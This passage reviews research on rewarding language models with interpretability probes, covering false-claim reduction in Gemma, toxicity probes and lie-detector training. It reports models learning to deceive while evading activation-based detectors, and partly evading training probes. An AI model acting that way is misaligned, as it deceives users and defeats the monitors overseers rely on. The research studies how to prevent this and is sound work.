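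Flint and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't prove an impossibility result. Their argument is strongest against a guarantee based on factual labels alone, and it doesn't rule out methods that learn about values or accept some risk of error.

### Rewards read from inside the model

Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, to provide feedback. A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a concept from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. For example, a probe might estimate how likely a claim is to be false. If a model already represents the concept people want, a probe might let developers reward that concept directly.

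*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google language model, to make fewer false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, first labelled claims in long answers as supported or unsupported, and the probes learned to predict such labels from Gemma's activations. During training, Gemma could maintain, retract or correct each claim that a probe flagged, and other probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward combined these scores with ratings for clarity and relevance. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas using Gemini throughout would have cost an estimated $344,000.

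The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of this reduction, 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. Another 13 points came from the corrections themselves, and 10 from the trained model making fewer false claims without any help. The last figure is the most direct evidence that training changed the model's ordinary behaviour. The trained model still made about 63 claims per answer, so it didn't achieve this reduction by saying less.

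The probes also kept working after this amount of training. During training, they read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma couldn't earn rewards by changing its own activations. When Prasad and colleagues later ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations, the probes selected successful corrections about as often as before.

But Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results. A probe that had learned to predict whether Gemini would find support for a claim would score as well as one that had learned to detect whether the claim was true. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand, which makes large errors less likely, but the ambiguity remains where Gemini and the human checkers would make the same mistake.

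In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested more directly whether a concept remains readable after training. They had a small version of Gemma write several replies to each toxic comment, then trained it to prefer the reply with the lowest toxicity score. The scores came from a text classifier in one condition and from probes in the others. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

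| Source of the scores | Toxic replies after training | Accuracy of unused probes | Accuracy of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Accuracy here is the chance that a probe ranks a toxic reply above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wehner and Fritz kept the unused probes out of training and fitted the new ones to the model's activations afterwards. Training on probe scores reduced toxicity slightly less than training on the classifier's scores, but it left toxicity easier to read from the activations.

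Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer replies by their probe scores encourages a model to keep the features that the probes detect. A simpler reason the probes still worked may be that they scored the replies before training started, so the model couldn't raise the scores by changing its activations. But this wouldn't explain why probes became less accurate after the model was trained on the classifier's scores, which were also computed before training. The experiment had one run per condition, and with 100 test comments, the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies.

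In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's score to the error that training minimised, so the model could reduce this penalty by changing its activations. The penalty had little effect on toxicity, which was 35% with it and 38% without it. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, which suggests that the model partly learned to evade them. New probes mostly recovered the lost accuracy, so the activations still contained information about toxicity.

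A model has a stronger incentive to evade a probe when evaluators reward deception. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied simulated evaluators who preferred lies to the truth unless a detector that read the model's activations flagged the lie. The detector's misses were therefore much like the learnable mistakes in Friedl and colleagues' theorem.

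Some models became honest, and others learned to lie without setting off the detector. In the worst conditions, more than 85% of responses were deceptive. When models learned from a fixed set of responses instead of generating their own, the figure stayed below 25% with realistically accurate detectors. More accurate detectors and a stronger pull towards an honest reference model also reduced deception. Keeping the detector fixed wasn't enough to prevent deception, because a model that tried many responses could find ones the detector missed.

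Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, along with separate monitors that are not used in training. Prasad and colleagues found that their model learned to correct itself more easily than it learned to fool the probes, but they acknowledge that this could change if training ran longer than their 360 steps.
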